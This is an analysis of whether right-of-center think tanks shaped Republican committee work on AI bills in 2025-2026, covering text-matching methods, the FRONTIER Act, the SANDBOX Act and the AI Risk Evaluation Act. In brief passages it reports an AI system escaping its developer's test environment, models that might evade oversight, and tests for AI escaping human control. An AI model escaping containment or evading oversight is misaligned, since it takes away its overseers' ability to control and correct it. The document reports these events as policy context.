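Researchers can also look for a think tank's words in a bill. Lerner compared testimony from 61 hearings with the text of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation. Lerner used plagiarism-detection software to find passages that shared at least five consecutive words, and removed agency names and common phrases by hand. Academics and people living around Washington generally shared more text with the bill than other speakers did, but campaign donors did not. Testimony on complex subjects also matched more often, which is encouraging for experts on technical subjects such as AI.

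In Lerner's clearest example, Bill Foster suggested that credit ratings have three digits, each giving the chance of default under a different level of economic stress. A section of the bill described the same system. The proposal is so unusual that the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But Foster was a House member at the time, so the match is not evidence that Congress listened to an outsider.

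Most matches are less distinctive. "A patchwork of state laws" is five words long and would pass the program's test, but people who have never met often use it, so a researcher needs to know how much overlap to expect by chance. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, calculated such a baseline for citations. Both sides cited 6.70 percent of the scientific papers in their data, compared with the 14.08 percent expected if party made no difference.

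The same method works for phrases. In an example with invented numbers, a think tank publishes a paper on preemption two months before a member introduces a bill. The paper contains eight stock phrases, such as "a patchwork of state laws," that each appear in half of all similar bills written without the think tank's help. It also contains ten unusual phrases that each appear in only one in 200 such bills.

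| Illustrative figures | Stock phrases | Unusual phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the paper | 8 | 10 |
| Chance that an unrelated bill contains each one | 50% | 0.5% |
| Matches expected by chance | 8 × 0.5 = 4 | 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 |
| Matches found | 5 | 2 |
| Probability of at least that many by chance | 36% | 0.1% |

The five stock phrases that the bill shares with the paper are almost worthless as evidence, because more than a third of unrelated bills would match at least as many. The bill shares fewer of the paper's unusual phrases, but only about one unrelated bill in 900 would share two or more of those.

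Even a match this strong could be accidental if a researcher searched widely. Comparing 100 papers with ten bills gives 1,000 pairs, and about one of them should match this strongly by chance. The calculation also assumes that phrases appear independently of one another. In practice, they often appear together, so the real probability of a chance match is higher.

Dates can rule out some explanations, but a paper published two months before a bill's introduction could still have come too late to influence the first draft, which may have circulated privately for months. The researcher should also search for the phrases in earlier documents, because the think tank and the drafters may both have copied a White House proposal or a state bill.

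Text-matching can also miss influence, because drafters often take an idea and write it in their own words. R Street's moratorium proposals had no definitions for the House to copy, so text-matching would probably have found little even if committee staff took the whole idea from Thierer.

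## What Republican committees did with these arguments

Republican committees spent most of 2025 on two arguments that free-market groups had been making, that the United States must beat China and that state AI laws are an obstacle. In 2026 several Republicans also took up frontier safety. Few of the resulting bills advanced far. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

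| Committee | Main AI hearings | Main bills | Usual framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | AI regulation and US leadership, May 2025; competitiveness, June 2026 | 2025 moratorium; Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Beat China with light, uniform rules and more energy |
| House Judiciary | Competition, April 2025; state AI laws, September 2025 | Backed the White House's call for a national framework | State overreach; censorship |
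| House Science | DeepSeek, April 2025; AI Action Plan, January 2026 | Ten AI bills approved in June 2026 | Scientific leadership and security |
| Senate Commerce | "Winning the AI Race," May 2025 | Senate version of the moratorium; SANDBOX Act; Take It Down Act | Freedom to innovate, with specific protections against abuse |
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley | Copyright, July 2025; chatbots and children, September 2025 | Hawley's own bills, including the AI Risk Evaluation Act | Corporate power, children and catastrophic risk |

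### Committee by committee

Brett Guthrie, the chairman of House Energy and Commerce, defended the 2025 moratorium as a way to compete with China. "We have to beat China," he said, and that required brain power, capital, energy and "the right regulatory structure," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium*. His committee worked on the last two in 2026. In July it considered bills on electricity demand and household electricity costs, according to House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Markup of 29 Bills, Full Committee* (2026). On September 1 a subcommittee took up the Open-Source AI Leadership Act along with bills on memory chips, quantum computing and teenagers' use of social media, also according to House Energy and Commerce Democrats.

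The open-source bill is a plausible case of think tank influence, because Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had long made the argument. His June 2026 testimony (Chilson 2026) cites a comment on open models that he sent to the Commerce Department in March 2024. But President Trump's AI Action Plan also promoted open models in July 2025, and a Republican drafting a bill would more likely have started with that plan.

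House Judiciary has mostly held hearings. A few weeks before the first of the two hearings in the table, Jim Jordan, the full committee's chairman, wrote to technology companies to ask whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI. That inquiry fits Bret Swanson's later warning at Heritage about a partnership between government and large AI firms, but Jordan had already been investigating social media censorship for years and had reason to ask without Heritage's prompting.

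On March 20, 2026, the day the White House released its legislative framework, Jordan, Guthrie, House Science chairman Brian Babin and the two top House Republicans promised to act on it. Their statement, the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), mentions beating China, certainty for innovators and children's online safety, but not catastrophic risk, which the White House framework also left out. They responded within hours, so they were probably following the president rather than any think tank.

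The House Science Committee did the most for federal testing of AI. On June 25, 2026, it approved ten AI bills, nearly all unanimously. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which passed 29-0, would write the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. After describing China's heavy investment in AI, Chairman Brian Babin presented the bill as a way to protect critical infrastructure (Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*), so Republicans could vote for it without holding any view on runaway AI.

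Three amendments to the bill, all written by Democrats, came closer to that subject. George Whitesides of California wanted CAISI to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. Bill Foster of Illinois asked for standards for AI agents, and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina added research on how models reach their results. The House Science Committee adopted all three by voice vote. Sam Hammond of FAI had asked House Oversight for similar work nine months earlier, but AI researchers had also been asking for it. FAI would deserve credit for these amendments only if it had persuaded Democrats.

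FAI's link to the center's budget is somewhat stronger. The bill authorizes $20 million a year, twice the maximum Congress allowed the center for fiscal 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte of California, the bill's sponsor, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, the figure FAI's Daniel King had recommended for the center. He withdrew it without a vote after Babin promised to settle the amount later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

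The committee was also moving away from the administration's budget. The White House had asked for a $325 million cut for fiscal 2026 that Democrats said would hurt AI work at NIST, the center's parent agency. In January its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told House Science that NIST should concentrate on advanced measurement and keep "political rhetoric" out of its work (Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026)). But Obernolte had already sponsored a bill in 2024 to establish a testing center, and House Science had approved it.

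In the Senate, Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee mostly worked on removing rules. Cruz also wrote the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI fakes, without the subject's consent and requires platforms to remove them. Trump signed it in May 2025. Ted Lieu, a Democrat in the House leadership, overlooked it when he told The Hill (2026) that he could not name "a single law" with AI guardrails that House Republican leaders had passed that term. His complaint is fair if limited to laws about developing AI models, which the act does not cover.

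Hawley is the main exception to the committees' preference for light regulation. He used his Judiciary subcommittee to hear from parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths, and in October 2025 he introduced the GUARD Act to keep AI companions away from minors. He and Representative Kat Cammack of Florida, a member of Energy and Commerce, reacted differently in March 2026 after a Los Angeles court found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive. Cammack doubted that the ruling was a "bombshell," while Hawley called it "hugely significant" and said Congress should ban AI chatbots for minors, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

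Hawley's bills fit the agenda of American Compass and the Institute for Family Studies. The conservatives who later formed the Alliance for a Better Future had settled on age limits for AI companions in September 2025, a month before Hawley introduced the GUARD Act. But Hawley had been attacking technology companies since his first year in the Senate, and the parents' testimony gave him a direct reason to act.

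### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026, as a discussion draft, a text that members publish for comment before introducing a bill. The 269-page draft covered schools, job data and research computing as well as safety. It would bar states from regulating AI development for three years and, in exchange, impose federal safety duties on the largest developers.

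The safety duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan would explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model from theft, and how it handles models that might evade oversight inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call.

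Developers would also report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model. Private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations, would regularly check whether each company's precautions were adequate. CAISI would move out of NIST, license the auditors and write rules against conflicts of interest.

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that auditors under an Illinois law will compete to be lenient because the state lacks the staff and legal powers to supervise them closely. Bullock also finds that California's law lets companies comply without revealing much. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, has published only a cursory plan. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for such plans.

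But Bullock found a gap in the draft's enforcement. CAISI could fine a company for refusing to hire an auditor or withholding records, yet a company that cooperated might be free to ignore the auditor's findings. The draft also protected employees from retaliation only when they reported a violation of federal law, so an engineer who told the government about a dangerous but legal experiment would have had no new protection.

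The draft's preemption clause, the hardest part to interpret, covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defined development as what a company does before release, such as training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. The clause would block California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, but a state could still require a chatbot to tell users that it is not human, because that rule concerns a product already in use.

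Trahan's office said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized." If the clause had preempted only those laws, Congress would have been replacing them with a stronger federal one, and Bullock thought most safety advocates would have supported the draft or stayed neutral. He doubted that a court would read the clause so narrowly, because no earlier federal law uses its phrase "specifically regulating." He called the draft the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption would do more harm than the rest of the draft would do good.

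The draft faced opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) reported that within a week of the draft's release, Trahan told reporters that something "needs to happen this year" and that the sponsors were open to changes.

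### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors introduced a shorter version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It kept the parts of the draft about the Commerce Department and narrowed the preemption of state law. States could not add their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but they would keep authority over consumer protection and the safety of minors, according to BillTrack50. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would receive the incident reports.

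The bill also let the commerce secretary order a company to suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The White House had improvised this power in June, when the Commerce Department had to stretch export law to force Anthropic to withdraw its models. A statute would set a defined standard, and a company could argue in court that officials had not met it.

The FRONTIER Act would cover companies based partly on how much they spend on AI research and development. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said this would spare startups from "unnecessary federal red tape," according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office. The spending test addresses the complaint that safety rules crush small firms, and it could also cover a well-funded newcomer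 with little revenue.

Bullock now called the legislation "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Other safety groups still wanted Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal rules were ready.

Guthrie, whose committee had to approve the bill, grew more cautious over the summer. On July 1 he said Congress needed an AI framework before the end of the year and that the bipartisan draft could be a good starting point (Whitford (2026), in *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was still in committee in early September. On September 16 Guthrie would not commit to a date for a committee vote and said it might not come until 2027. "I think a bill of that magnitude needs work," he said (Mark (2026), in *No AI regulation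 until next year*).

### How the think tanks responded

FAI gave the bill the clearest support of any think tank covered here. Hammond praised it for concentrating on "the handful of companies pushing the frontier" and leaving everyone else alone. Trahan's office published his endorsement, which suggests that a Democratic sponsor thought a conservative's approval would help. FAI had advised on the testing center's budget, so Hammond was partly praising a policy his own colleagues had promoted.

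The Alliance for a Better Future called the FRONTIER Act a "serious step forward," and the bill came close to meeting the group's demand for "no preemption without protection." Brad Littlejohn of American Compass chairs the Alliance's policy council, so the statement is good evidence that populist conservatives can accept a federal safety law that overrides some state rules. It is weaker evidence of American Compass's own position, because the Alliance does not speak for American Compass.

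The American Action Forum, another center-right group, was more detached. Its *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the June draft as an attempt at a middle ground. It raises the questions of where development ends and deployment begins, and whether transparency is enough to manage frontier risks.

Offices that want the views of R Street, the Abundance Institute, Heritage and AEI should ask them directly, but those groups' earlier writing suggests where they would agree and object:

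- **R Street.** The June draft would have blocked state rules on frontier models and given CAISI oversight of their safety, much as Thierer had asked House Judiciary to do. But he did not ask for mandatory audits, and he usually opposes rules written in advance.
- **Abundance Institute.** The bill licenses auditors rather than models, which may satisfy Chilson, but he would probably want tight limits on the commerce secretary's emergency power.
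- **Heritage.** The bill could fit the vague safeguards that Swanson and Jay Richards recommended in June. Swanson's July column points the other way, especially since OpenAI backed key parts of the bill in September.
- **AEI.** Daniel Lyons would likely doubt that auditors can foresee a general-purpose model's dangers. Will Rinehart's complaint about secret standards is a better argument for the bill, which would replace some official discretion with published rules.

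### The SANDBOX Act and the AI Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2025, nine months before the Obernolte-Trahan draft, two Republican senators introduced nearly opposite bills within three weeks of each other.

| | SANDBOX Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Cruz | Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat | Obernolte and Trahan |
| Agency in charge | White House science office | Energy Department | Commerce Department |
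| Main mechanism | Temporary waivers from federal rules | Government testing before release | Published plans, private audits, incident reports |
| State laws | Left in place | Left in place | Overridden on the same safety duties |

Under Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a company could ask the White House science office to waive or change a federal regulation that got in the way of an AI product. The company would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and how it would limit them. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for a total of up to ten years. The White House would report to Congress on which rules companies had managed without, so that Congress could consider repealing them.

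The Abundance Institute and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported Cruz's sandbox bill, and the consumer group Public Citizen opposed it. Thierer's testimony recommending sandboxes to states came eight days after Cruz introduced the bill, so it was not the source. The White House's AI Action Plan, which Dean Ball helped draft before returning to FAI, had recommended sandboxes in July. Free-market ideas could have reached Cruz through that plan, but he could also have taken the idea from financial regulation, where sandboxes were already common, or from Utah, which had one for AI.

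Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a testing program at the Energy Department. The department would look for signs that a system could escape human control or that an adversary could weaponize it. A company that released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options up to and including nationalizing the development of superintelligence.

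Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. That threshold is easy to check, but it can miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently. The FRONTIER Act's test of company size could similarly miss a dangerous model built by a small firm. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is much more demanding than the FRONTIER Act in one respect, because officials would examine the model themselves instead of relying on private auditors.

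AI safety advocates generally welcomed Hawley's bill. The free-market groups' objections to government approval of models apply to it, and Lyons's argument against an FDA for AI would also apply to the Energy Department's program. The populist groups share Hawley's distrust of AI companies but do not necessarily support his bill.

Three months before Hawley's bill, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network asked the House China committee for tests covering the same two dangers. That is a more specific match than a general call for testing. But Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed licensing advanced AI in 2023, so Beall could at most have influenced the details.

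### Why frontier safety gained ground in 2026

The Mythos model best explains the timing of the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which appeared two months after Anthropic announced the model. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that its hacking abilities motivated her to support the bill. Obernolte had already supported a federal testing center since 2024 and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption of state laws, so Mythos probably helped him find a partner but didn't change his views.

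Later incidents strengthened an existing case. When Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the FRONTIER Act, she cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment "just this week." She had already backed the June draft seven weeks earlier, so her interest in the issue predated the escape.

The White House is a less convincing explanation for the June text. In its March framework, it asked for preemption but not for safety plans or audits, and it issued its executive order only two days before the 269-page draft came out. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic came eight days after the draft. That action may have influenced the emergency power in the July bill, and it gave Republicans who disliked improvised controls a reason to want a statute. The administration probably contributed most by starting to test models itself, which let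 Republicans support testing without seeming to oppose Trump.

AI companies mostly published their proposals too late to shape the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's chief executive called for mandatory testing on June 10, and OpenAI supported parts of the bill in September, though either company may have made its case privately before then. OpenAI's support may do more to help the bill pass than it did to shape it, but it will also strengthen Swanson's suspicions of regulatory capture.

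Public opinion may explain why members felt safe making the change, but not why it came in June, since voters had favored safeguards both before and after Mythos. Pressure from organized groups had a more visible effect on the July revision. Safety groups objected to broad preemption in June, and the sponsors narrowed it after seven weeks of consultation.

State legislatures also influenced the bill. Bullock found that parts of the draft's transparency section came almost word for word from California's SB 53. The strongest textual match for any part of the bill is therefore with a law from a Democratic state, rather than with a conservative think tank's work. State laws also gave Republicans a reason to act, because companies wanted one federal standard to replace them.

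Ball's plan for competing private inspectors resembles the draft's private verification organizations, but his June essay came out after the draft. He borrowed the idea from Gillian Hadfield, who had developed it in 2019 with Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic. Fathom, a nonprofit that praised the FRONTIER Act, also promotes a market of independent verifiers. FAI probably helped make the idea respectable among Republicans, but it was one of several groups doing so.

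These dates suggest that Mythos created the opportunity to legislate, that much of the text came from state laws, and that Obernolte kept negotiating because he wanted to preempt those laws. The think tanks contributed most visibly on CAISI's budget and through Hammond's public support.

### How far each framing traveled

The stages in this table come from public votes and texts. The confidence levels apply only to whether right-of-center think tanks helped each argument reach its stage.

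| Framing | Furthest stage reached | Example | Confidence that think tanks contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws are a patchwork | Voted on by both chambers | 2025 moratorium passed the House; the Senate removed it | Medium: Thierer proposed a moratorium first, but companies and members wanted one too |
| Deny China advanced chips | Voted on in committee | Three chip bills | Low to medium: allied groups wrote in support after the committee votes |
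| Beat China with American open models | Voted on in subcommittee | Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Low to medium: Chilson argued for open models early, as did the White House |
| Remove federal rules that slow AI | Matched in bill text | SANDBOX Act | Low to medium: the Abundance Institute backed it, but the Action Plan offered a nearer source |
| The government should test for security risks | Voted on in committee | AI Security and Innovation Act, 29-0 | Low to medium: FAI promoted funding; Obernolte had backed a center since 2024 |
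| Large developers should disclose and audit catastrophic risks | Matched in bill text | FRONTIER Act | Low to medium: FAI endorsed it; much of the text follows California |
| AI could escape human control | Voted on in committee | Whitesides amendment on autonomous AI research | Low: Democrats wrote it |
| Protect children and families | Enacted | Take It Down Act | Low: victims, parents and members' own views are likelier causes |

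The evidence does not support high confidence that any of these arguments influenced the committees. A dated draft or a staffer's account could raise confidence for FAI or R Street, since both had contact with the committees before their ideas appeared in legislation. Confidence would be harder to raise for child protection, because so many other people were asking for the same thing.

The most successful arguments also needed little explanation to Republicans. The committees cite competition with China in their statements on deregulation, power plants, chips and testing. That argument can justify a federal safety program as easily as the removal of state rules, so a chair who repeats it at a think tank's urging does not necessarily support the think tank's policy.

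### What changes in January 2027

The current Congress ends on January 3, and every bill that has not become law expires with it, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to introduce the FRONTIER Act again. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Guthrie said in September that a vote might wait until the following year, but he might no longer control it by then.

Republican chairs can expect to become ranking members, the senior members of the minority, unless their party chooses someone else. They will lose control of hearings and bills but can still choose a witness and offer amendments. The House minority also gets about a third of the committee's staff positions, so some of the aides think tanks have trained will lose their jobs or move elsewhere.

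Republican chairs could put a free-market scholar and someone like Hammond on the same panel, but a ranking member with only one witness seat will have to decide whether the party's answer to a Democratic safety bill is opposition, a narrower bill or a demand for preemption. Written amendments and private advice will matter more for think tanks, since neither depends on an invitation to testify.

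Republicans will keep some power over the result because they can still use the Senate's 60-vote requirement to block bills, and Trump can veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. For almost any AI law, getting Trump's signature is therefore easier than overriding his veto.

The Cato Institute built its post-election advice on this point. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the new Congress to want heavy-handed AI regulation and the administration to prefer a light touch. Londono thinks the threat of a veto could lead to a law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. This approach is more accommodating than simple opposition and gives Republican offices something to negotiate for. But the advice assumes that the president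 will consistently prefer light regulation, and in June the administration took Anthropic's best models off the market. Other conservative advice after the election dealt with the outgoing Congress, such as Tiahrt's plea in Townhall to keep the chip measures out of the defense bill.

Democrats thought the White House framework neglected workers, privacy, transparency and ways for consumers to seek redress, and some had considered waiting for a majority before making a deal, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in June that Republicans had blocked proposals on children's exposure to AI and on data centers (Office of Rep. Lofgren). The new chairs can take up both subjects without Republican permission.

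Preemption may be the most valuable thing Republicans have to trade. Democrats who want federal safety rules will need Trump to sign them, and the White House has been asking Congress since March to override state AI laws. FAI and the Alliance for a Better Future have already praised a bill that combines narrow preemption with audits. Republicans who prefer R Street's or Cato's lighter approach would have to decide how much federal oversight to accept in return for a single national standard. Hawley has another option, because a Democratic majority could take up his and Blumenthal's testing bill, which would leave state laws alone.
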